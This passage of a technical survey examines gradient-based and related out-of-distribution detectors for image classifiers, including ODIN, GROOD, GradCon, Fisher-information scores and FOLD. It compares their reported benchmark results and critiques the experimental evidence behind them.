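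The total keeps growing with the step size until the first-order approximation fails, so the rule selects roughly the largest step that still works as intended on ID images. Such a step helps only if it raises ID scores more than OOD scores, and ID images alone are not enough to identify exceptions such as the LSUN patches, where the best ε for the CIFAR-10 networks was zero. The six ε values in *Generalized ODIN* run from 0.0025 to 0.08, so the rule always applies some perturbation.

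*Generalized ODIN* also changes the classifier. Softmax probabilities take for granted that the image belongs to a known class, and the rule of conditional probability makes this assumption explicit:

p(class | ID, x) = p(class and ID | x) / p(ID | x)

For an unfamiliar image, both numbers on the right may be small, say 0.09 and 0.10, yet their ratio is 0.90. The new classifier copies this structure by computing each logit as a quotient, fᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x)/v(x). A small extra layer computes the divisor v(x), a number between 0 and 1, from the feature vector. The divisor acts like a temperature that varies by image. In the DeConf-C version, uᵢ(x) is the cosine similarity between the feature vector and a learned weight vector for class i, and the detector uses maxᵢ uᵢ(x) as its score.

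During training, the network can reduce its loss by raising the correct uᵢ or by lowering v. The hope is that typical images mostly get a high uᵢ and unusual ones a low v, but training does not force v to equal p(ID | x). DeConf-C needs a newly trained classifier, so it is not post-hoc. On CIFAR-100, using it reduced a DenseNet's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9%.

The table gives FPR95 in percent for a DenseNet. The results for ODIN tuned on OOD images come from Lee and colleagues' earlier experiments with the same architecture.

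| ID data | OOD set | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | ODIN, ε from ID images | DeConf-C, ε from ID images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 43.7 | 3.8 | 40.8 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 76.3 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 6.2 |
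| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN tuned without OOD images improved on MSP by only 3 to 8 points. Its AUROC was lower than that of MSP on five of the six natural-image sets in the full comparison. Losing the OOD images seems to have hurt ODIN considerably, though in two of the CIFAR-100 rows it did better without them. Tuning on the test distribution should not make a detector worse, so differences between the trained networks or the search ranges probably explain part of the gap between the results with and without OOD images.

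The last two columns use the same rule for ε, so the large difference between them comes from the new classifier and its score. To test the perturbation separately, *Generalized ODIN* compares results with and without it on a network trained on CIFAR-100. The perturbation helped, and the size of the gain depended on the score. That test does not cover CIFAR-10, where the AUROC losses occurred.

Another experiment used DomainNet, whose 345 classes each appear in several styles, including photographs and sketches. The classifier was trained on photographs of 173 classes. The next table gives the AUROC in percent for photographs of new classes and for the training classes in other styles.

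| Test images | MSP | ODIN | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| Sketches of training classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| Quick drawings of training classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 |

ODIN and DeConf-C beat MSP when the style changed but lost to it when only the classes changed. If OOD means "an unknown class", as it does in most of this literature, the first row is the relevant one. The results also suggest that some of ODIN's success on shrunken or cropped scenes may be due more to how the images look than to their unfamiliar content.

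### Held-out classes as a substitute for OOD data

Detectors that don't use input gradients have the same tuning problem. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed that the ranking of several recent detectors can change with the OOD set used for tuning. They instead remove some classes at random from the training data, train a new network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as OOD. They repeat this with different random choices, pick the detector settings with the best average AUROC, and use them on the original network. For CIFAR-10, they removed one to five classes, with ten random choices for each number, so they trained 50 extra networks.

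The benefit depends on how many settings the detector has. VRA, which reshapes the network's activations, has three. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, it reached an AUROC of 71.8% when Mondal and colleagues tuned it on Gaussian noise, 85.7% when they used adversarially perturbed ID images, and 86.2% when they used held-out classes. A nearest-neighbour detector with one setting scored about 89.6% with all three kinds of tuning data.

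Mondal and colleagues did not test ODIN. Tuning ODIN on held-out classes might make it close to MSP, as it did in the original CIFAR-100 experiment, and ODIN would then lose its large gains on far-OOD images.

### ODIN without its gradient on ImageNet

The perturbation has a weaker record on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues set ε to zero there and give no figures for the perturbed version, so their ImageNet results for "ODIN" use only temperature scaling and no gradient.

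This version did about as well as energy. Averaged over the four standard OOD sets, its FPR95 on a ResNet was 73.0%, compared with 77.0% for MSP and 71.0% for energy. On a DenseNet, the figures were 53.2%, 64.5% and 51.3%, respectively. Any later ImageNet comparison that copies these settings under the name "ODIN" provides no evidence for or against using input gradients.

For CIFAR, Huang and colleagues used ε = 0.004, the top of ODIN's original search range. With this setting, on a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN had a lower FPR95 than MSP on cropped LSUN (26.1% versus 66.3%) but a higher one on SVHN (94.8% versus 86.3%). Energy's FPR95 was 21.9% on LSUN and 89.0% on SVHN. ODIN's results combine the effects of temperature and perturbation, so they do not show which caused the failure on SVHN.

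*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) gives more direct evidence from a small grid search over ODIN's settings on two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-101 and the small vision transformer DeiT-Tiny. Kazanskii and Kasianov tried temperatures of 1, 10 and 100 and ε values of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and chose the combination with the best AUROC on a tuning split. Their OOD sets were ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of test images for the same classes, and the part of ObjectNet whose classes also occur in ImageNet.

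| Classifier | OOD set | Selected T | Selected ε | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-V2 | 1 | 0 | 62.3% |
| DeiT-Tiny | ImageNet-V2 | 1 | 0 | 58.8% |
| ResNet-101 | ObjectNet | 1 | 0 | 88.9% |
| DeiT-Tiny | ObjectNet | 10 | 0 | 88.8% |

The search selected no perturbation in all four cases. In three of them it also selected no temperature scaling, which leaves plain MSP. But both test sets contain only classes that the networks were trained on, so their images are ID under the usual definition by class. The perturbation therefore did not help detect a change in how familiar objects look, but these tests do not show whether it helps with new objects on ImageNet. Kazanskii and Kasianov describe tuning on a single split and do not explain why the selected temperature for DeiT-Tiny differs between the two test sets.

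### GAIA: attributions at internal layers

A detector that works on internal features does not have to backpropagate all the way to the pixels, and features may also reflect the differences between classes more directly than pixels do.

GAIA, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats abnormal attributions as a sign of OOD data. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an image, or each internal feature, contributed to a prediction, and many of them use the gradient of the predicted class's output. *GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) describes GAIA as using gradient-based attributions in feature space and combining statistics for each channel (one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces) with patterns of zeros. GAIA therefore depends on a gradient for each test image.

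ElAraby and colleagues tested GAIA on three CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Its mean AUROC on near-OOD images was 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points, compared with 88.0% and 0.3 points for MSP. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, GAIA scored 86.2% and MSP 77.8%. On ImageNet-1k, GAIA scored 67.0% on near-OOD and 90.2% on far-OOD images, while MSP scored 76.0% and 85.2%. GAIA thus seems more useful for images that differ clearly from the training data than for similar ones. The comparison covers only the complete detector, so it does not separate the gradient's contribution from that of the features.

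### GROOD: a gradient that needs no backpropagation

ElAraby and colleagues differentiate with respect to an artificial point in feature space, the "OOD prototype" q. They compute the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class, and q is meant to lie away from these means. To build q without OOD data, they mix each training image's early-layer activations, half and half, with the average activations of the second most likely class. They pass these mixtures through the rest of the network and average the resulting feature vectors.

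For a test image, the negative distances from h to the class means and to q serve as logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities, including a probability p_ood for the artificial prototype:

p_ood = exp(−‖h − q‖) / (exp(−‖h − q‖) + Σᵢ exp(−‖h − μᵢ‖))

Next comes the cross-entropy loss with one of the real classes as target. Its derivative with respect to the position of q is

∇_q L = p_ood · (h − q)/‖h − q‖

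The choice of real class makes no difference, because q enters the loss only through the softmax denominator. The fraction is a unit vector pointing from q to h, so the gradient's length is p_ood. GROOD computes and stores this gradient for every training image. It treats a test image as suspicious if its gradient is far from the nearest stored one.

Inputs A and B from the toy example have the same class probabilities under the original classifier but different features. Suppose A is 1 unit from its class mean, 5 from each of the other two and 4 from q, while B is 3, 4 and 4 units from the class means and 2 from q. Then p_ood is 0.05 for A and 0.61 for B, so their gradients have very different lengths.

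GROOD needs no backpropagation at test time because its formula uses only the feature vector and some stored points. The formula is derived from a gradient, but the detector is a nearest-neighbour search on transformed features. The table below gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10. The third row comes from the main comparison by ElAraby and colleagues, and the other rows come from their ablation study.

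| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the OOD prototype | 79.9 | 84.3 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 89.4 | 92.4 |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| Distance to the nearest training gradient (GROOD) | 91.2 | 93.8 |

ElAraby and colleagues compare the first row with the last and conclude that gradients capture more than distances do. But the first row uses the distance to a single point, while p_ood also depends on the distances to all the class means. Nearest neighbours in the original feature space are a fairer control, and the advantage over them is less than one point. It is larger on ImageNet-1k, where GROOD scored 78.9% on near-OOD and 94.8% on far-OOD images, compared with 71.1% and 90.2% for the same control. The transformation can clearly help, even though it uses only quantities from the forward pass.

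Another of their experiments also concerns tuning on the test data. When they built q using 100 images from the OOD set they were about to test on, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1k rose to 91.0%. With a prototype built from a mixture of other OOD sets, it was only 79%, about the same as with no OOD images.

### Gradient Short-Circuit: removing sensitive features

An OOD image can get a high logit because a few of its features happen to match the weights of some class. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, try to remove these features before computing the score:

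1. Run the network and note the predicted class c and the feature vector h.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit f_c with respect to h.
3. Set to zero the 5% of features with the largest absolute gradients, which gives an edited vector h′.
4. Estimate the new logits from a first-order approximation, without a second forward pass.
5. Use the energy score of the new logits.

The perturbation has the opposite aim to ODIN's: it lowers the predicted logit and relies on OOD images falling more.

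For convolutional networks, Gu and colleagues apply the edit to the input of the last layer, where the mathematics becomes very simple. Since f = Wh + b, the gradient of f_c is just the row of W that belongs to class c. It is the same for every image that the network assigns to that class, so a table with one list of features per class could replace the backward pass. The approximation in step 4 is exact:

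f + W(h′ − h) = Wh′ + b

Suppose the predicted class in the toy example has weights (1, 0.5, 1.25) and no constant term. Inputs A and B, with features (3, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2), then both have a top logit of 3.5. The method removes the third feature because its weight is the largest. A's logit stays at 3.5, while B's falls to 1.0. If the first weight were the largest, the method would remove the first feature instead, and A's logit would fall more than B's because A's first feature is larger.

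The method therefore relies on OOD images getting their logits from a few heavily weighted features and ID images getting theirs from many. Gu and colleagues assume this explicitly in their theoretical analysis. If no feature contributes more than a fraction α of an ID image's logit, removing k features leaves at least a fraction 1 − αk. This explains why the method works when the assumption holds, but gives no independent reason to believe the assumption.

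They also motivate the method by observing that gradient directions are consistent around ID images and disorganised around OOD images. At the input to a linear last layer, gradient direction cannot distinguish two images with the same predicted class, because their gradients are identical. In the vision transformers they tested, they edit the final encoder output, where the gradient can vary between images if a normalisation layer follows it.

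With a DenseNet, the method's reported average FPR95 over six OOD sets was 7.9% for CIFAR-10 and 23.2% for CIFAR-100, compared with 13.9% and 28.3% for the best competing method and 26.6% and 68.5% for Energy. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its average FPR95 over the four standard sets works out to 24.9%.

The ImageNet figures need checking because the results for MSP, ODIN, energy and several other baselines are identical to two decimal places for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, which is unlikely for two different networks. The CIFAR-100 ablation also reports 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting that is listed at 23.2% in the main results.

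That ablation compares zeroing the selected features, shifting them slightly, and removing the component of h along the gradient. Zeroing worked best, and zeroing 10% of the features improved FPR95 from 25.8% to 24.1%. All these variants use the gradient, so comparing them does not show how much it contributes. A useful control would zero the same number of features, chosen at random or by largest activation.

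Gu and colleagues measured a running time about twice that of MSP, compared with three times for ODIN and almost four times for their own method with a second forward pass. Even the factor of two seems avoidable for a linear last layer, because the backward pass reduces to looking up a row of W and recomputing the logits takes one matrix multiplication.

### P-OCS: random perturbation outside the feature subspace

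P-OCS still uses a perturbation but no gradient. In *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) first find the feature subspace, the few directions that contain most of the variation among ID feature vectors. They use principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the data varies along them. They assume that OOD features vary more in the remaining directions, known as the orthogonal complement.

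The detector subtracts the mean ID feature vector from h to get z and splits z into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. It leaves the inside part alone. It multiplies the outside part, r, by a random matrix A, which mixes and rescales its coordinates. The distance that z moves is the OOD score, so its negative fits the convention that higher means ID:

S(x) = −‖Ar − r‖

This procedure uses no loss or derivative, and its score depends on the image only through r. If r is zero, the feature vector does not move, and if r doubles in length, so does the movement. In the toy example, suppose that ID features have mean zero and vary only in the first two directions. A then lies within the subspace and does not move, while B and C each have a part of length 2 outside it and will generally move. The length of r would separate A from B and C just as well without a random matrix.

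Huang, Deng and colleagues report perfect detection on a set of skin-disease images (AUROC 100%, FPR95 0%), but only with the pooled features just before the classifier. One block earlier in the same network, the AUROC was 82.8% and the FPR95 was 98.6%. On ImageNet classifiers, they report better results than MSP, energy and Mahalanobis scores combined with ReAct, a method that clips unusually large activations.

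Their ablation of the perturbation reports perfect scores with one, two and three random steps, and an AUROC of 99.8% and an FPR95 of 42.0% with no steps. But with no steps, the published formula gives every image a score of zero, and hence an AUROC of 50%. The two reported numbers are also incompatible. If 42% of OOD images pass at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the AUROC cannot exceed 1 − 0.42 × 0.05, or about 97.9%. The ablation therefore cannot show whether the random perturbation improves on simply measuring the length of r.

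## Gradient angles and Fisher information, from 2020

ODIN and its successors adjust an image or its features without changing the network's weights. A weight gradient instead describes how the weights would have to change to fit the image. Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020) argued in *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* that the direction of this change is informative as well as its size. An unfamiliar image should need a larger change than a familiar one, and in a different direction.

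They tested the idea on anomaly detection, a task closely related to OOD detection in which the training data has no class labels and anything unlike it counts as abnormal. Their network is an autoencoder, not a classifier. Its encoder compresses an image x into a short code, and its decoder produces an approximate reconstruction x̂ from that code. Training minimises the reconstruction error L, here the mean squared difference between x and x̂. An autoencoder trained only on images of the digit 0 learns to reproduce curves, so it can rebuild the curved parts of a 5 but not the straight ones. For this reason, detectors have long used a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly.

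### Moving the manifold

The images that the decoder can produce form a surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Kwon and colleagues draw this manifold as a flat plane, with normal images on or near it and anomalies off it. The autoencoder maps an anomaly to some point on the plane, and the reconstruction error measures the distance between the anomaly and that point. The weight gradient describes how the plane would have to move to reach the anomaly. Kwon and colleagues expect the gradients of normal images to lie along the manifold, because fitting another normal image hardly moves it, and the gradients of anomalies to point away from it at right angles.

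The picture is loose, because the manifold consists of images and the gradient is a list of changes to weights. A simple decoder shows more exactly what the gradient contains. Suppose its last layer is fully connected and computes x̂ = Va + c from an input a. For an image with n pixel values, the gradient of the reconstruction error is

∂L/∂V = −(2/n)(x − x̂)aᵀ

This is an outer product, like the last-layer gradient of a classifier. The reconstruction error depends only on the length of the residual x − x̂, but the gradient also depends on the residual's direction and on a. Two images with equal reconstruction errors can therefore have gradients that point in quite different directions. The forward pass already provides every quantity in the formula for this layer.

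### The Fisher kernel

Kwon and colleagues also justify their approach with a tool from statistics. They treat the decoder as a probability model P(x | θ), where θ stands for its weights. If the pixels have Gaussian noise of fixed size, minimising the squared error is the same as maximising log P(x | θ). Three definitions follow:

- The Fisher score of an image is the gradient of its log-likelihood: U(x) = ∇_θ log P(x | θ).
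- The Fisher information matrix is the average of its outer product with itself over the data: F = E[U(x)U(x)ᵀ].
- The Fisher kernel compares two images: K(x₁, x₂) = U(x₁)ᵀ F⁻¹ U(x₂).

The matrix F plays the same role as the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score. Its inverse discounts directions in which gradients are usually large. In a model with two weights, for example, the squared gradient might average 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with the two gradient components uncorrelated. The gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same length, but UᵀF⁻¹U is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so the second is more unusual.

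The detector does not follow directly from the kernel. Kwon and colleagues want the kernel value with training data to be larger for an anomaly than for a normal image. But the kernel is a kind of dot product, which grows when two gradients are better aligned, and their detector uses poor alignment as the sign of an anomaly. The kernel and the detector agree only if the gradients of anomalies are long enough to outweigh their poor alignment. The detector also leaves out F⁻¹ and the gradients' lengths.

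### GradCon

GradCon (short for "gradient constraint") trains the autoencoder so that the gradients of normal images point in similar directions. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the reconstruction error L and backpropagate it to get a gradient gᵢ for each decoder layer i, without updating the weights yet.
2. Compare gᵢ with ḡᵢ, the average of that layer's gradients over all earlier training steps, using cosine similarity: cos(gᵢ, ḡᵢ) = gᵢ·ḡᵢ / (‖gᵢ‖‖ḡᵢ‖).
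3. Average the cosines over the decoder layers and flip the sign to get the gradient loss L_grad.
4. Update the weights to reduce L + αL_grad, with α = 0.03.

The cosine is 1 for two gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a decoder layer has three weights and an average gradient of (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. A normal image has the gradient (1, 2, 2), also of length 3. Its dot product with the average is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. An anomaly has the gradient (−2, 2, 1), whose dot product with the average is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so its cosine is 0. This gradient also has length 3, so only the angle distinguishes the two images. Gradients can also differ only in length. For example, (10, 20, 20) is ten times as long as the normal image's gradient but has the same cosine.

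At test time, GradCon combines the alignment with the reconstruction error. With the sign chosen so that higher means more normal, the score is

S(x) = −L − βL_grad

where β = 4α = 0.12. If both example images have a reconstruction error of 0.05 and the decoder has only this one layer, the normal image scores −0.05 + 0.12 × 0.89 = 0.06 and the anomaly scores −0.05.

Under plain gradient descent with a constant step size, each update subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient, so the average of all past gradients is proportional to the starting weights minus the current ones. A descent step on an image whose gradient aligns with this average would move the weights further in the direction they have moved during training. GradCon uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each update, so this holds only roughly. It still explains why the average of past gradients is not zero, whereas the average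 gradient over the training data would be zero at a minimum of the loss.

### Separating alignment from reconstruction error

For CIFAR-10, Kwon and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each of the ten classes and treated the other nine as anomalies. They scored the test images by each loss on its own. They also tried variational autoencoders, which add a "latent loss" that pushes the codes towards a Gaussian distribution. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the ten classes.

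| Network | Reconstruction error | Latent loss | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 56.4 | – | – |
| Autoencoder trained for alignment | 55.4 | – | 66.1 |
| Variational autoencoder | 52.6 | 58.3 | – |
| Variational autoencoder trained for alignment | 52.8 | 55.0 | 64.7 |

Alignment performed best with both kinds of network, and training for it lowered the reconstruction error's AUROC by at most one point. Adding the reconstruction error to the alignment raised the AUROC only from 66.1% to 66.4%, so nearly all of GradCon's performance here comes from the gradient.

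The reconstruction error is a weak baseline, though. Its AUROC was 35.3% with cars as the normal class and 39.0% with trucks, well below chance, probably because many other CIFAR-10 images are plainer and easier to rebuild. Alignment scored 61.9% and 70.9% on these two classes. Excluding them reduces alignment's average lead from 9.7 points to 4.9, and on birds, cats and dogs the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error was slightly better.

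The ablation includes no results for gradient alignment in an autoencoder trained without the extra term, or for gradient length. The evidence therefore supports training a network for alignment and then measuring that alignment, but it does not establish that direction is more informative than length.

On CIFAR-10, GradCon narrowly beat two neural anomaly detectors, OCGAN (65.7%) and Deep SVDD (64.8%), and also beat kernel density estimation, a classical statistical method (61.0%). At an AUROC of 66%, a detector ranks about one in three pairs of normal and anomalous images wrongly. On handwritten digits, GradCon scored 97.3% and the two best competitors scored 97.5%. On images of clothing, it was level with or slightly ahead of the detector GPND, with an AUROC of 93.3% to 93.8% depending on the share of anomalies. Its clearest advantage was its small size, about 231,000 parameters compared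 with 6.3 to 13.7 million for three of its competitors.

Another test used traffic signs photographed under eight adverse conditions, such as snow, haze and a dirty lens, with clean photographs as the normal data. Alignment beat an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error under every condition on average, by 8.9 AUROC points for snow and 61.2 for rain. The lead on rain partly reflects a weak baseline. Since AUROC cannot exceed 100%, the reconstruction error must have scored below 39%, so it tended to rate rainy signs as more normal than clean ones.

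The traffic sign results also gave some support to using several layers. For overexposed or underexposed signs, individual decoder layers scored between 78.1% and 85.9%, and averaging across them gave 89.1%. Kwon and colleagues found that the layers nearest the code contributed most on CIFAR-10, where the normal and abnormal classes differ in content, and that the final layer mattered more for the traffic signs, where the conditions alter colours and edges.

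### Why the angle does not carry over directly

GradCon requires an autoencoder trained for the purpose on one kind of normal data, so its results do not automatically apply to an ordinary classifier. A classifier that nobody trained for alignment has no reason to give ID images similar gradients, and its last layer gives a reason to expect the opposite. Since the gradient there is the outer product of the error vector and the feature vector, the cosine between the gradients of two images is a product of two cosines:

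cos(gradient₁, gradient₂) = cos(error₁, error₂) × cos(h₁, h₂)

Inputs A and B from the toy example share an error vector, so the first factor is 1. The second factor depends only on the features and is 3/√50, or 0.42. Another ID input has probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), so it belongs to the second class. With the predicted class as target, the error vectors of A and this input are (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, −0.10, 0.05), which have a cosine of −0.5. Two ordinary images can therefore have opposing gradients just because they belong to different classes, and no single average direction suits both. GradOrth, a 2023 detector for classifiers, instead compares the gradient with a subspace of directions.

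### From the angle to the size

Dauncey and colleagues measure the size of the gradient rather than its direction. They work with generative models that assign each image a likelihood, including diffusion models and variational autoencoders. These models often give OOD images higher likelihoods than their training data, so a low likelihood is not a reliable sign of an OOD image. A model trained on CIFAR-10, for example, typically assigns higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

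The Fisher matrix supplies a natural measure of size, U(x)ᵀF⁻¹U(x), which is the kernel of an image with itself. Computing it exactly is out of the question for a large network. Even GradCon's small autoencoder, with its 231,000 parameters, would need a matrix of about 53 billion entries. Dauncey and colleagues found that the large entries of F lie on its diagonal, and this motivates a much simpler approximation. If the part of F that belongs to layer l is roughly a constant cₗ times the identity matrix, that layer contributes

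Uₗᵀ Fₗ⁻¹ Uₗ ≈ ‖Uₗ‖² / cₗ

which is its squared gradient norm up to a constant. Taking the logarithm turns the unknown constant into a fixed shift, log ‖Uₗ‖² − log cₗ, and a detector that compares each layer with its usual values on ID data never needs to know it. Their detector estimates the joint density of the layers' gradient norms on ID data and flags images with an improbable combination. Because the norms of different layers are only weakly correlated, each adds some information.

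For most pairs of models and datasets, this detector outperformed the typicality test, which flags an image if its likelihood is unusually far above or below the ID average. The comparison shows that the gradient is more useful than the likelihood alone in these models. It is weak evidence about classifiers, because their forward pass produces quite different scores.

*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) applies layer-wise gradient norms to partially trained generative models, and emphasises that these scores, unlike likelihoods, do not depend on how the data is represented. If a reversible function r, such as a brightness curve, re-encodes every image, the log-likelihood of each re-encoded image is that of the original minus log |det ∂r/∂x|. This term can differ between images and so change their ranking by likelihood. But it does not contain the model's weights, so it does not affect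 the gradient with respect to them.

### Fisher information in a classifier

A classifier models the probability of a label given an image, so its Fisher matrix for a single image averages over labels:

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ UₖUₖᵀ, with Uₖ = ∇_θ log pₖ

The average uses the classifier's own probabilities, so the designer does not have to choose a target distribution. *Detecting unusual input to neural networks* (2020) was an early attempt to flag inputs with a quantity derived from the Fisher information matrix. It gives an example in which the classifier's own error probability was misleading while the Fisher quantity came close to 100%. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) compares the matrix for a test input with a low-rank approximation of the matrix for the training data. An input is suspicious if its prediction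 is sensitive to weight changes that hardly affect predictions on the training data. The paper reports detection comparable to or better than existing methods, with less computation.

Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the matrix to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. They find that it is higher for OOD inputs, and that it connects the size of the features with the uncertainty of the output. For the last layer, the connection takes only a few lines to derive. The gradient of log pₖ is (eₖ − p)hᵀ, where eₖ has a 1 for class k and zeros elsewhere. Its squared length is ‖eₖ − p‖²‖h‖², using ordinary Euclidean lengths, and ‖eₖ − p‖² = 1 − 2pₖ + ‖p‖². Averaging over the classes gives

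trace F(x) = ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

The second factor is zero for a completely certain prediction and largest for an undecided one. Both factors come from the forward pass. The toy inputs show a weakness of multiplying them:

| Input | ‖h‖² | 1 − ‖p‖² | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 10 | 0.185 | 1.85 |
| B (OOD) | 5 | 0.185 | 0.93 |
| C (OOD) | 5 | 0.620 | 3.10 |

A high trace correctly marks C as unfamiliar, but B looks more familiar than A because B's feature vector is shorter. Wherever ID images have longer feature vectors than OOD images, the feature-length factor raises their trace while the other factor lowers it. Nguyen and colleagues also see limitations in the product, and their final detector adds separate terms instead. They describe its performance as competitive.

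### Local flatness

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Methods that estimate uncertainty from this curvature had relied on the assumption that the loss is flatter for ID data than for OOD data, and Park and colleagues tested this assumption. The table gives the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply.

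| Training data | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet-1k | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

The assumption held on every dataset, and curvature also increased from near-OOD to far-OOD images. But a Hessian over all the weights is too expensive for a practical detector, so theirs, called FOLD, differentiates the energy score log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) twice with respect to the feature vector. The last layer is linear, which leaves a short formula:

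∇²ₕ log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix in brackets is also the classifier's Fisher information with respect to the logits, and its trace is the factor 1 − ‖p‖² from the previous formula. FOLD uses the trace of the whole expression, which equals Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ − w̄‖², where wₖ is the row of W for class k and w̄ is the average of these rows weighted by p. The trace is large when the classifier divides probability between classes with very different weights. Computing it requires no backpropagation, and Park and colleagues measured a running time close to that of a forward pass.

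In this form the score depends on the image only through p, so it cannot separate A from B. FOLD therefore first divides the feature vector by ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1, and recomputes the probabilities. This separates A and B, but in the wrong order. With α = 1 and no constant term in the last layer, A's top probability falls further than B's, to 0.56 compared with 0.65, because A has the longer feature vector. B therefore now has the lower curvature.

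On real images, the division helps, but it also helps MSP. The next table gives the AUROC in percent without normalisation and with an intermediate α.

| Score | CIFAR-10, none | CIFAR-10, partial | ImageNet-200, none | ImageNet-200, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 | 91.9 | 87.4 | 88.3 |
| FOLD | 89.7 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 88.7 |

Without feature normalisation, curvature performs about as well as MSP. When both use the same normalisation, curvature leads by at most half a point. Most of FOLD's improvement over plain MSP on these two datasets therefore comes from normalising the features.

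FOLD's performance depends heavily on α. Full normalisation works well on CIFAR-10 but reduces AUROC on ImageNet-200 to 62.2%. With α set by hand, FOLD averaged 87.2% over four ID datasets, compared with 86.2% for a nearest-neighbour detector and 85.4% for energy. Park and colleagues also offer a version that chooses α without OOD data. It deletes the correct class's logit from the outputs for ID validation images and picks the α that best separates these altered outputs from the originals. This version averaged 86.2%, the same as the nearest-neighbour detector, and scored 79.8% on CIFAR-100, slightly below energy's 80.2%.

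## The size of weight gradients, 2020 to 2021

GradCon compares the directions of gradients in an autoencoder trained for the purpose. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) instead measures the size of gradients in ordinary classifiers. Both methods rely on the intuition that an unfamiliar image requires a larger change to the weights.

GradNorm, which Huang and colleagues introduced a year later, relies on the opposite assumption, that in-distribution images have larger gradients. Both detectors did well in their inventors' experiments. Their assumptions differ because the detectors use different labels in the loss and use the resulting gradient norms differently.

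### A label that marks every class

Lee and AlRegib get a gradient for an unlabelled test image by using a "confounding label", a kind of label that the network never saw in training. They chose this over trying each class as the label in turn, which takes more computation as the number of classes grows. An ordinary label has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, while a confounding label has either no 1s or at least two. In their detection experiments, they use a label with a 1 for every class.

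They explain the idea with a classifier trained only on dogs and horses that is given an image labeled "car". If the image shows a dog, the network already has features that describe it and only needs to connect them to the new label. An unfamiliar image would also require new features, so the total change should be larger. This intuition about learning does not depend on the particular loss function.

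The detector works as follows:

1. Run the image through the classifier.
2. Compute the binary cross-entropy between the outputs and the all-ones label. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. When every answer should be yes, it reduces to L = −(1/K) Σₖ log qₖ, where qₖ is the predicted probability of class k.
3. Backpropagate the loss to all the weights and biases.
4. For each layer's weights, and separately for its biases, add up the squares of the gradient entries. This gives a list of squared L2 norms.
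5. Pass the list to a small neural network with two fully connected layers, which classifies the image as ID or OOD.

As a first check, Lee and AlRegib trained an 18-layer ResNet on MNIST's handwritten digits and compared gradients across datasets. The digits had smaller gradients than house numbers or natural photographs, and the difference was clearer in some layers than in others. The datasets overlapped much more in their loss values. Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, repeated the comparison and found that activation sizes in the layers also overlapped. The gap in gradient size was smaller when they trained the classifier on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so MNIST was an especially favourable case.

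### Results and follow-ups

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Lee and AlRegib reported an AUROC of 99.8% on SVHN, 93.2% on TinyImageNet and 99.9% on LSUN. MSP scored 88.3%, 90.1% and 92.8%. With SVHN as the ID data, their detector scored at least 99.8% on all three OOD sets, while MSP stayed below 84%.

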